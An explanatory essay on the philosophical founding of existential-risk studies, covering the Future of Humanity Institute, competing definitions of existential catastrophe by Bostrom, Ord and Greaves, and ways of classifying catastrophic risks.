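# Armchair analytic philosophy as the founding method of existential-risk studies

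## The field and the philosophers who founded it

Existential-risk studies is the study of threats to humanity's survival and long-term future as a single subject. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, though researchers dispute the exact wording. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not it is permanent, and many authors set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity. A plague that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors never recovered. Researchers study nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence, along with more speculative dangers.

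Accounts of the field usually start in 2002, when the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper that grouped existential risks under one definition. Philosophers also wrote many of the works that later researchers cite for their terms and aims, and they applied the habits of their discipline. Critics think those habits cut the field off from evidence. Defenders answer that nobody can collect statistics on events that have never happened, so the field has to begin with careful reasoning.

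### The armchair method

Analytic philosophy is a tradition of defining terms precisely, setting out arguments step by step and testing them on cases. Suppose someone proposes that one disaster is worse than another exactly when it kills more people. An analytic philosopher looks for a pair of disasters, real or invented, for which that principle gives an answer few people can accept, then either revises the principle or argues that people should accept the answer.

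The armchair method is inquiry by reasoning, definition and imagined cases, without gathering new observations, though it may use facts that others have gathered. An inquiry counts as "armchair" because of where it gets its data, however careful it is. For example, Bostrom argued in 2003 that delaying space settlement forgoes an immense number of possible lives. He took his estimate of the number of stars from astronomy and did the rest by argument and multiplication.

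Scientific theorists also work at desks, but their theories have consequences that someone can later check. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres 2024), a history of the field up to 2020, gives a good example. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing dust into the stratosphere and blocking the sunlight. If they were right, there ought to have been a very large crater of the right age, and the rediscovery of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico around 1990 persuaded most scientists. Physical evidence of this kind can't test an argument that extinction would be far worse than any smaller disaster, so philosophers look for inconsistencies in the argument and for cases where it goes wrong. However, some claims by the field's founders, such as estimates of how often natural events might wipe out a species like ours, do depend on geological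 evidence and could turn out false.

Scenario planning also uses imagined futures, but to test an organisation's plans. Planners in a company or ministry write a handful of contrasting, plausible futures and ask how their present plans would fare in each. The oil company Shell made the practice famous in the 1970s. A scenario is useless to a planner if nobody finds it plausible, whereas a philosopher's imagined case can be as far-fetched as the author likes. The philosopher's case holds everything fixed except one feature, so that readers can judge whether that feature matters, and the result is a claim about a principle.

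Two further ideas let this sort of reasoning produce numbers. The first is subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident someone is. Someone who puts the chance of nuclear war this century at 0.1 is reporting a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency, because there is no series of earlier nuclear-armed centuries in which to count wars.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An action with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives and no effect otherwise has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as an action certain to save 100.

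### From the atomic scientists to *The Precipice*

Physicists worried about human extinction well before philosophers made it a subject of study. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and two years later created its Doomsday Clock, set at seven minutes to midnight. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, one of the founders of analytic philosophy, joined Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists in a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Russell's involvement slightly blurs the division between scientists and philosophers, but the warning rested on what scientists believed about radioactive fallout and required no philosophical argument.

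By the early 1980s some scientists feared soot more than fallout. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled what became known as nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere and blocks sunlight, so temperatures drop and harvests fail. Beard and Torres call this way of working the "etiological approach", from the medical word for the study of causes. The researcher picks one trigger and follows a fairly simple chain from it to the catastrophe.

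The philosophical work began a little later. Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher at Oxford, ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a short comparison between a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) was a whole book on human extinction. It surveyed the threats one by one and defended the "doomsday argument", an attempt to infer humanity's prospects from our place in the order of human births.

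Bostrom's 2002 paper defined an existential risk by the loss of humanity's potential, so the term covers more than extinction. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the cosmologist Martin Rees put civilisation's chance of surviving the next hundred years at about one half. Beard and Torres think that figure has little scientific value, though they grant that it drew attention to the subject.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2008 he and the Serbian astrophysicist Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection with sections on risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. A conference that year brought together many of the people involved. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened at Cambridge in 2012. In 2020 Toby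 Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had trained in computer science, published *The Precipice*, which set out the whole case for general readers.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The institute owed its existence to James Martin, who had made his money in information technology and gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) that a small portion of the gift went to Bostrom, enough to pay a few people for three years. The institute was based in the Faculty of Philosophy.

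At first, the Future of Humanity Institute worked mainly on subjects other than existential risk. Its first major project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Bostrom had only three salaried researchers besides himself. One of them, Anders Sandberg, later wrote the institute's own retrospective, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he describes as neither unbiased nor complete. He recalls that in those years the staff felt they had to produce papers other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant topics, to pay the bills. The institute's work shifted towards existential risk around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on the subject in 2009, but the chapter on artificial intelligence outgrew the rest and became a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Large grants followed, including £13.3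 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2018, and at its peak the institute had around 40 staff.

The Future of Humanity Institute's relations with the faculty went badly. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The university has explained its decision only in general terms, but Ough quotes a former member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Testimony from Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, is more relevant to the question of method. He told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. So although the institute was part of a philosophy faculty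 for 19 years, it was never typical of academic philosophy.

Its account of its own method supports this. Sandberg singles out the use of approximate numbers to settle qualitative questions. If one consideration is many orders of magnitude larger than another, even a rough estimate will rank them correctly, as long as the uncertainty spans fewer orders of magnitude than the gap. He links this to "exploratory engineering", pioneered by the engineer Eric Drexler, which uses established physics and engineering to describe a machine that nobody has built, and so gives a lower bound on what future technology could do. The staff also looked for "crucial considerations", facts or arguments that would radically change the expected value of a course of action. Sandberg compares finding one to realising that you have been holding the map upside down.

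A researcher can do all of this from an armchair if others have already done the physics. Some of the institute's work, however, needed new data or close contact with practitioners. Its researchers surveyed specialists on when they expected machines to match human abilities, and worked with the insurer Amlin to study how shared catastrophe models might endanger the whole insurance industry. In 2021, they and outside colleagues published a statistical study of which government measures had slowed COVID-19. Most of this work came years after the founding papers. The armchair label fits Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003 well but only partly describes the institute's later work.

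The institute recruited from computer science, mathematics and economics as well as philosophy, and by Ough's account it eventually employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Sandberg could talk neuroscience to the philosophers who interviewed him for his job. But he complains that the administrative structure around the institute made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy. If a philosophy faculty controls senior appointments, philosophy keeps some influence over the research even when most of the staff have degrees in other subjects.

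The label "Oxford" also only partly fits the founding group. Bostrom began his studies in Sweden and took his doctorate at the London School of Economics, and Leslie worked at the University of Guelph in Canada. The Future of Humanity Institute marks both of Bostrom's founding papers as "pre-FHI" in its list of key works. Parfit, Ord and the institute itself were at Oxford, and some of the group had close personal ties there. In 2006 Bostrom and Sandberg were both lodging in Parfit's house, where Bostrom collected the rent from the other tenants.

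### Did philosophers found the field?

Philosophers have a weak claim to founding the field if that means being the first to treat human extinction as a real possibility with natural causes. The atomic scientists did so half a century before Bostrom, and the nuclear-winter researchers had worked out a model of one route to disaster before Parfit's book appeared.

Beard and Torres know this history well and still choose 2002, though they name Leslie and Rees as important contributors. They give two reasons. First, earlier authors had mostly studied particular threats, whereas Bostrom treated existential risk as one thing with many causes. Second, earlier authors had worried about extinction and the collapse of civilisation, whereas Bostrom worried about anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its potential, including permanent stagnation. Both changes are conceptual, so a philosopher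 can make them by defining a term, and climate modelling could not produce them.

Dating the field from when someone named its subject and set its boundaries somewhat favours philosophers, because the person who does this will probably be someone whose work is defining concepts. If the field instead began with the first organised effort by experts to avert human extinction, 1945 would be a reasonable starting date.

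Beard and Torres write that when the early existential-risk scholars studied how a disaster might happen, they largely fell back on the methods of the concerned scientists before them and examined the threats cause by cause. The philosophers added a name for the whole class of risks, an argument for why it should matter more than other classes, and some purely probabilistic reasoning, such as the doomsday argument. That contribution was substantial, but narrower than the claim that philosophy founded the field implies.

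Beard and Torres divide what followed into three "waves", or paradigms in the sense of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. They tell the waves apart by how researchers define key terms, what values motivate them, how they classify risks and what methods they use.

The first wave, in the 2000s, combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism. Transhumanists think people should use technology to transcend their biological limits. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone who will ever live. Together, these views imply that missing out on a future in space would be a colossal loss. The group was optimistic about technology, but it came to focus on catastrophe because the technologies that could bring about that future could also destroy everyone first.

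The second wave grew with effective altruism, a movement that took shape after 2009 and tries to do the most good with the available money and time. It brought in longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Researchers of this wave did not have to be transhumanists. They relied openly on expected value and subjective probability, and they used expert surveys and simple mathematical models more than the doomsday argument. The movement's money also helped found or support several research centres.

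The third wave came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its members stopped sorting risks by a single main cause. They study how failures spread through connected systems, and they consider humanity's vulnerability and exposure as well as the hazard itself. They also disagree more among themselves about ethics and generally spend less time on it.

Beard and Torres warn that the waves are not separate schools. Many scholars have moved between them without feeling any change of mind, and the later waves have not displaced the earlier ones. Beard and Torres guess that longtermist effective altruists were still a large part of the field, perhaps a clear majority, at the time of writing. Torres is a former longtermist who became an outspoken critic of longtermism. That does not make the description of the first wave wrong, and it relies on Bostrom's own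 texts, but a sympathetic historian might have given the transhumanism less room.

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text. In July 2024 the search returned 3,437 documents.

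They then grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap. A shared reference counts for less the more often the whole collection cites it. A work cited 500 times in the collection adds only 1/500 to the strength of the link between two papers that cite it, while a work cited by those two alone adds 1/2. This weighting prevents a few famous works from making all the documents look similar. They next used software to find groups of documents with strong links to each other. They discarded stray documents, read titles and abstracts, and dropped the clusters in which "existential risk" meant something else, such as the danger an illness poses to a single patient.

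Jehn and colleagues used 1,105 selected documents to map the links between the ten remaining clusters. One cluster holds the founding texts. The others cover artificial intelligence, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology. Annual output rose from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. The foundations and governance clusters made up a larger share between 2000 and 2010 than later. A food-security cluster appeared in 2015, and papers on pandemics increased sharply in 2020. Jehn and colleagues describe a literature that began with a narrow set of more philosophical discussions and slowly branched out. By citations and by the catalogue's relevance score, the most prominent works on the two kinds of risk are still Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 collection and *The Precipice*.

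This fits the account of a philosophical founding but only weakly supports it. Ten documents a year is a small sample for estimating shares. The foundations cluster also covers more than philosophy. It includes work on planetary boundaries, geoengineering and the estimation of rare events, and its most productive author is Seth Baum, a risk scholar who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. The method groups documents by shared references rather than by how their authors argue, so it placed *The Precipice* in the food-security cluster. The reviewers judged the early literature "more philosophical" after reading the documents, which is probably right, but they did not measure it.

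The search terms are a bigger difficulty, because the review looked for "existential risk", which Bostrom introduced in its present sense, and "global catastrophic risk", which he and Ćirković made prominent. A search for those phrases finds the people who adopted them and misses almost everyone who studied the same dangers in other words. It would have turned up a philosophical beginning almost regardless of what physicists and engineers had been doing. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that the literature relevant to such risks is much larger than the literature that uses the terms. Nuclear war is the clearest example. Scientists have studied it as a threat to civilisation since before the field had a name, yet it has no cluster of its own in the review, and most research on it shares too few references with the existential-risk literature to appear connected at all.

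## Defining existential risk

Bostrom's main addition to earlier work was the concept of existential risk, so what the field studies depends partly on how he defined it. Conceptual analysis tests a definition against cases, as philosophers do with principles. Between 2002 and 2020, Bostrom, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, Ord's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, used this method to produce four main definitions.

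An existential risk is a chance of an existential catastrophe. Some definitions describe the risk and others the catastrophe. This makes little difference, except that a risk depends on what people know at the time. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) counted the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but given what people knew then, there was some probability of disaster.

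### Bostrom's two definitions

Bostrom's 2002 paper defines an existential risk as one with a possible outcome that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive but have permanently lost most of what they could have become. Bostrom contrasted these risks with disasters from which humanity could recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this definition sets the threshold needlessly high and leaves out mass suffering on a planetary scale. Bostrom did say that a disaster humanity can endure may still be very serious, but he wanted a separate category for disasters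 it can't endure.

The 2002 definition doesn't explain "potential". Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom mostly means the potential to become "posthuman", a stage at which technology has transformed human abilities. He also admits that we can't classify some futures without knowing what is desirable, a problem he leaves unsolved. In his example, if a desirable future has to include most of the people alive today, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of us would have died by then.

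*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) revised the wording, defining an existential risk as one that "threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". The word "premature" allows for the fact that everything ends eventually. If our descendants flourish until the universe runs out of usable energy, they have succeeded. The word "desirable" makes explicit that only some kinds of potential are worth protecting.

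The 2013 paper also judges what is premature by reference to technological maturity, the point at which humanity's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest level that is feasible. Extinction before that point is premature, and survival without ever reaching it is "permanent stagnation", one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. A civilisation doesn't have to use every possible technology to be mature, as long as it could quickly develop and deploy them if it chose. Bostrom cares about maturity because a mature civilisation could produce far more of whatever is valuable, including enormous numbers of long and fulfilling lives.

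He also changed his mind about how to classify extinction. In 2002 he wrote that if it were better not to exist, collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction, even one that would be fairly benign under some theory of value. This makes the core of the concept easier to apply, because nobody has to settle whether extinction is bad before classifying it.

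### Expected value, then potential again

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, began with the simplest definition, on which only extinction counts, and tested it on an imagined case. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and makes rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage was done when the regime took over. Bostrom's definition counts the takeover as the existential catastrophe because it destroyed humanity's potential.

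Cotton-Barratt and Ord then changed one detail, giving humanity a slight chance of escape. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out exactly the kind of event we want to avoid. If it is one, and people later escape and recover, then the loss of potential was never permanent. They concluded that potential comes in degrees and redefined an existential catastrophe as any event that wipes out "a large fraction of expected value". By "value" they meant whatever we care about, and they based the expectation on objective probabilities rather than anyone's degree of confidence.

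For example, suppose the future is worth 100 units if people are free and nothing if they are not, and that before the takeover freedom seemed certain. A regime with a one-in-ten chance of ever falling cuts the expected value from 100 to 10. If the hope of escape later disappears, the expected value drops from 10 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe, though a much smaller one. If people escape instead, it goes back up to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a large rise like this an "existential eucatastrophe", after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The drawback of their solution is that an existential catastrophe no longer has to be permanent.

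The introduction to *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) returns to the idea of potential, describing existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This is shorter than Bostrom's wording and leaves out technological maturity and expected value. It also omits extinction, since an extinct species has no potential left. Ord explains that losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures: a world without humans, one in which civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, or one in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can escape.

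### Greaves on what "potential" could mean

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, considers three meanings of "potential" in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) and thinks only one of them works.

If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, then a takeover by a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling destroys no potential, because the best future is still possible. Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, but this excludes many of the feared catastrophes, including tyranny, that would happen precisely because people acted badly. The remaining option is how well we should expect things to go, given how people are likely to behave. This is expected value, so Greaves thinks Ord's and Bostrom's definitions, properly understood, come to much the same thing as the 2015 definition, though she says her argument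 isn't watertight.

She also asks what the "large fraction" is a fraction of. Scales of value have no natural zero. A drop from 100 to 10 looks like a loss of 90%, but if we add 900 to every number on the scale, the same drop is from 1,000 to 910 and looks like a loss of 9%. Greaves therefore measures losses against immediate, painless extinction. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

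where E is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) is its expected value if C happens, E(X) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once, and α is a large fraction such as 0.5 or 0.9. With α at 0.5, an event has to be more than half as bad as extinction. The test is only useful if extinction would itself be enormously bad, which Greaves assumes for simplicity while noting that some philosophers deny it.

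In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes over the world, and people reasonably hope to overthrow it because they don't know that its technology has made it permanent. Later they find out. The discovery should make them much more pessimistic, so if we measure an event by how much hope people should lose on learning of it, the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather say that it is evidence of one that had already happened. She therefore asks what difference an event would make to the future, holding fixed whatever the event doesn't cause, which is called counterfactual imaging. The discovery didn't make the dictatorship permanent, so by this measure it is not an existential catastrophe.

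Greaves prefers a definition that restores permanence, on which an existential catastrophe causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", given the available evidence. She adds "permanent" to exclude an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal. But the word also brings back the difficulty that Cotton-Barratt and Ord found in Bostrom's definition. If people overthrow a tyranny they had little chance of escaping, the loss wasn't permanent, yet Greaves still wants to call the takeover an existential catastrophe. She could say that the loss only has to look permanent on the evidence at the time, but she doesn't say so explicitly.

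### Four hard cases

The table shows whether each event is an existential catastrophe under each of the four definitions. Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss only some of these events, so several of the answers are inferences from their wording.

| Case | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A war kills 99% of people, and humanity later recovers | No: humanity recovers | No: technological maturity is still within reach | Yes if recovery was unlikely after the war, otherwise no | No: humanity keeps its potential |
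| People live contentedly for a billion years without advanced technology | Yes: they never become posthuman | Yes: this is permanent stagnation | Depends on how much better the future would otherwise have been | Depends on what "potential" includes |
| A world tyranny ends after a thousand years, and humanity recovers | No: humanity recovers | No: the delay is short on this scale | Yes if escape was unlikely at the start, otherwise no | Probably no: people were not locked in |
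| Flourishing successors replace humans | No: they are intelligent life from Earth | No: it might be very desirable | No, if their future is worth about as much as ours | No: "humanity" includes new moral agents |

How the war is classified depends on the odds of recovery under the 2015 definition, and on what actually happens under the others. The difference is smaller for someone making plans before the war, who can't know whether the survivors will recover. Such a war could be an existential risk on any of the definitions, but how large a risk depends on facts that conceptual analysis can't supply. In 2002 Bostrom thought the survivors might fail to rebuild an advanced society because we have already used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. By 2013 he expected that they would eventually rebuild, and wanted anyone who disagreed to explain what would stop them.

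The length of a disaster matters little on Bostrom's definitions. In the 2013 paper, he calls even a delay of several million years "brief". A tyranny could therefore last a thousand years, or some forty generations, without being an existential catastrophe.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, point out that Bostrom's definition puts a sustainable and fair society that lasts a billion years without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They suspect that few people would see the two as morally equivalent. Outcomes in the same category needn't be equally bad, but Bostrom does say that stagnation is of "comparable seriousness" to extinction. He could exempt a society that was able to develop advanced technology quickly but chose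 not to, since it would already be technologically mature, though he might then ask whether it was wasting most of its potential.

All four definitions allow successors to replace us, provided their future is good enough. Bostrom sees no reason to value the boundary of a biological species, and thinks permanently preventing humans from transforming themselves might itself be a catastrophe. Ord gives a different reason for talking about humanity. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are existential risks just about humanity*, quotes him as saying that humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and that the word "humanity" should include any new moral agents we create. The definitions don't distinguish between people changing gradually by choice and being killed by whatever replaces them. Cremer and Kemp object that this is a different subject from human extinction.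 They would rather study the existing species, because researchers can observe people and ask them what future they want.

### Thresholds, hidden values and the Long Reflection

Cremer and Kemp complain that none of these definitions gives a threshold for how much potential must be lost before the loss is "drastic", or for how sure we must be that it is "permanent". Two careful analysts could agree on every fact about a hazard and still disagree about whether it is existential, so Cremer and Kemp think the definitions are unfit for rigorous or replicable risk assessment.

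Greaves answers that a vague definition suits a vague concept, and that setting α at 50% is as reasonable as 90%. Bostrom compares existential risk with democracy. A jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, though harder cases call for a judgement about values. A vague term can still guide inquiry because researchers can start with the clear cases. This is a good reply for choosing topics, but it works less well for estimating the total risk, because moving the threshold can change the estimate. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists repeatedly report Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction, although he meant something much broader.

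Cremer and Kemp's objection about values applies most strongly to the more abstract definitions. Bostrom at least states his commitment to technological maturity openly, so a reader can reject it. Ord leaves "potential" open in principle, but Cremer and Kemp observe that his last chapter dwells admiringly on expansion into space. He also treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they say he doesn't explain why such a life would be worth so much less. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not think it would be.

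Ord proposes postponing the resolution of disagreements about values. Humanity should first reach "existential security", where existential risk is very low, and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp think this is the wrong order. If we won't know what our potential is until the reflection, we can't yet say what threatens it, or know when we are secure enough to begin reflecting.

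Bostrom had already given the best reply in 2013. People who are unsure what to aim for have a reason to keep their options open, even if they don't know which option is best, and extinction closes all of them. Cremer and Kemp accept part of this, granting that an asteroid strike could remove many plausibly good futures and that hardly anyone wants to live through a nuclear winter. But they point out that we presumably want to keep open only the good options, and that people disagree about which those are. Slowing down technology looks like a risk to a transhumanist, while speeding it up looks like a risk to many others. The appeal to open options is therefore a good argument that extinction would be a catastrophe, but it can't settle whether a permanent limit on technology would be one.

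Extinction is therefore the clear core case. People with opposed values can agree on whether anyone is left alive, and most of them want to avoid extinction, though for different reasons. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. Greaves mentions some dissenters, who give priority to reducing suffering or think human extinction would be a net benefit to other animals.

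Cremer and Kemp want to separate the study of extinction and global catastrophe from the ethics of which futures are worth having. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already advised people to say "extinction risk" wherever that term would do, since everyone understands it. Separating the two makes risks easier to assess, but a researcher who studied only extinction would miss the risk of permanent tyranny. Greaves thinks that even people who don't mind extinction would probably want a concept that covers such a tyranny.

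### What the definition did to the research agenda

Bostrom announced a draft of the 2002 paper in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, where he said he wanted a better view of the threats as a whole. His definition groups hazards by outcome, whatever their causes. His list includes asteroids, engineered viruses, nuclear war, exhausted mineral deposits and a stable world government that stops technological progress. These have almost nothing in common as physical or social processes, so no existing discipline would have had a reason to study them together.

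The definition also gives some subjects lower priority. In 2013 Bostrom worried that new research money would go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, or to global catastrophes with little chance of being existential. He thought other areas, including machine superintelligence, advanced nanotechnology and totalitarianism, were far more important. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody knows enough to sort disasters this neatly. Economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead, and deciding whether a catastrophe is existential requires forecasting its effects on the whole future. This is a serious problem for disasters that leave survivors, which include most of the hard cases.

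Counting stagnation as a catastrophe affected how researchers could argue more than what they studied. In 2002 Bostrom thought stagnation was much less likely than sudden extinction and shouldn't dominate anyone's thinking. But including it changes how one evaluates precautions. A world government with powerful surveillance might prevent someone from releasing an engineered virus, which would be a clear gain if existential risk meant only extinction. Under Bostrom's definition, the same government could itself be an existential risk if it became permanent and stopped further progress.

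## Sorting risks into kinds

Once researchers have defined their subject, they have to divide it up, and how they do so affects which questions they ask and which specialists they consult. Someone who classes a lethal outbreak as a natural hazard will ask how often such viruses emerge and consult a virologist, while someone who classes it as a public health failure will look at budgets and quarantine laws and may consult an economist or a lawyer. Researchers in existential-risk studies have sorted catastrophes by how they end, what sets them off, and how they spread through the systems people depend on.

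An imagined volcanic eruption beside a busy strait helps to compare these schemes. It is far smaller than a super-eruption, which throws out about 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock and ash, and it kills few people directly. But it closes the strait to ships for months, and its haze in the upper atmosphere cools several farming regions, causing two years of poor harvests. The number of people who go hungry depends on grain stocks, other trade routes and what governments do.

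### By outcome

In 2002 Bostrom sorted risks into six boxes by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and treated probability as a third dimension. Existential risks fall only in the global and terminal box. He divided that box into four classes, which he replaced in his 2013 paper.

| 2002 | 2013 |
|---|---|
| Bang: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
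| Crunch: people survive but never become posthuman | Permanent stagnation: people survive but never reach technological maturity |
| Shriek: a posthuman world arises but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable | Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is badly and irreparably flawed |
| Whimper: a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value | Subsequent ruination: a mature civilisation with good prospects later ruins them for good |

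The 2013 classes are tidier than the 2002 ones. If a species died out over centuries through infertility, the 2013 scheme would class this as extinction, but it would fit none of the 2002 classes, because the end isn't sudden and nobody survives it.

Because Bostrom sorted risks by outcome, one cause can appear in several classes. In the 2002 paper, a badly programmed superintelligence is a bang if it kills everyone and a shriek if it takes over and pursues the faulty goals its makers gave it. Within each class, however, he listed scenarios mostly by cause and added an entry for "something unforeseen". He listed the bangs in rough order of likelihood.

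The imagined eruption would normally be a global endurable risk, and so outside the field. Bostrom lists volcanic eruptions among the familiar disasters that are "mere ripples" for humanity as a whole, and he left even supervolcanoes off his list of bangs because he thought they were too unlikely to cause human extinction. If the hunger led to wars that permanently ended industrial civilisation, the same eruption would have caused a crunch.

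Sorting by outcome therefore draws attention to whether the survivors could rebuild, which a death toll can't show. But it leaves out how a disaster, such as a volcanic eruption, leads to that outcome. Knowing that a disaster would be a crunch doesn't help anyone decide whether to consult a volcanologist or a grain trader. Sorting by outcome also sets aside mass suffering from which humanity recovers, as *Endgame Philosophy* complained.

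### By cause

Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 collection sorted risks by origin into nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. In *The Precipice*, Ord similarly divided risks into natural ones, existing human-made ones such as nuclear war and climate change, and future ones such as engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. Jehn and colleagues consider the book one of the clearest statements of the approach that assesses each large hazard separately.

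According to Beard and Torres, this etiological approach gave the early field a well-defined research programme of finding the triggers and removing them. The headings also match existing expertise fairly well, so an editor who wants a chapter on asteroids knows whom to ask.

The boundaries between causes are less clear than the headings suggest. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that large nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert create a risk of accidental war, although states build them deliberately. Later, Torres classified the agents who might use a destructive technology, including apocalyptic terrorists and misaligned machines, and Bostrom classified the ways new technologies could leave civilisation vulnerable.

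Our eruption belongs under the heading of nature, beside asteroids. Volcanologists can estimate how often eruptions of this size occur and how much haze they produce, which is useful for planning. But an author looking for hazards large enough to threaten humanity will probably leave this one out and write about super-eruptions instead. The heading is also incomplete, because people contributed to the risk by choosing to send so much trade past a volcano.

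### By how systems fail

Disaster researchers have long distinguished a hazard from people's vulnerability and exposure to it. In 2018 Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, scholars of disaster law and policy in Copenhagen, applied this distinction to existential risk. As Beard and Torres summarise it, vulnerabilities are weaknesses in social, political, economic or legal systems that make humanity more likely to succumb to a hazard, and exposure is the contact between those weaknesses and it.

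In our case, the hazard is the ash and haze. The vulnerability is that some countries have small grain reserves and no other supplier, and their exposure is the share of their food that passes through the strait or grows under the haze. The same eruption could be a nuisance in one decade and a disaster in another. Liu, Lauta and Maas concluded that a hazard that isn't existential in itself could still set off an existential catastrophe. They called such catastrophes "boring apocalypses" and noted that small shocks appear to have destabilised vulnerable societies in the past. However, hazard, vulnerability and exposure don't by themselves explain how a failure in one region reaches the others.

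In the same year, Avin, Wintle and colleagues made that spread a separate part of the analysis in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*. They broke each scenario into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure worldwide, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. A critical system is one whose disruption beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They arranged these systems in levels, from basic physical conditions through cells and organs to ecosystems and the technology that supplies food and health care. Failures can spread through air and water, through human networks such as trade and air travel, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms.

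Avin and colleagues then listed eight scenarios and marked which critical systems each would damage and by which mechanism. Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war shared a pathway, because all three could block sunlight and ruin harvests. The 2008 collection would put nuclear war under a different heading from the other two. Grouping the three together gives planners a stronger reason to consider ways of producing food without sunlight, which might help in all three cases.

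The framework can also classify the moderate eruption, though it isn't one of the eight scenarios. The critical system is food. The haze spreads through the air and the food shortage through trade. The third component covers the failure to build up reserves and negotiate agreements. The useful specialists here include political scientists and lawyers, as well as psychologists who study short-term thinking. Avin and colleagues hoped their scheme would show which disciplines to "have at the table" when a new risk appeared.

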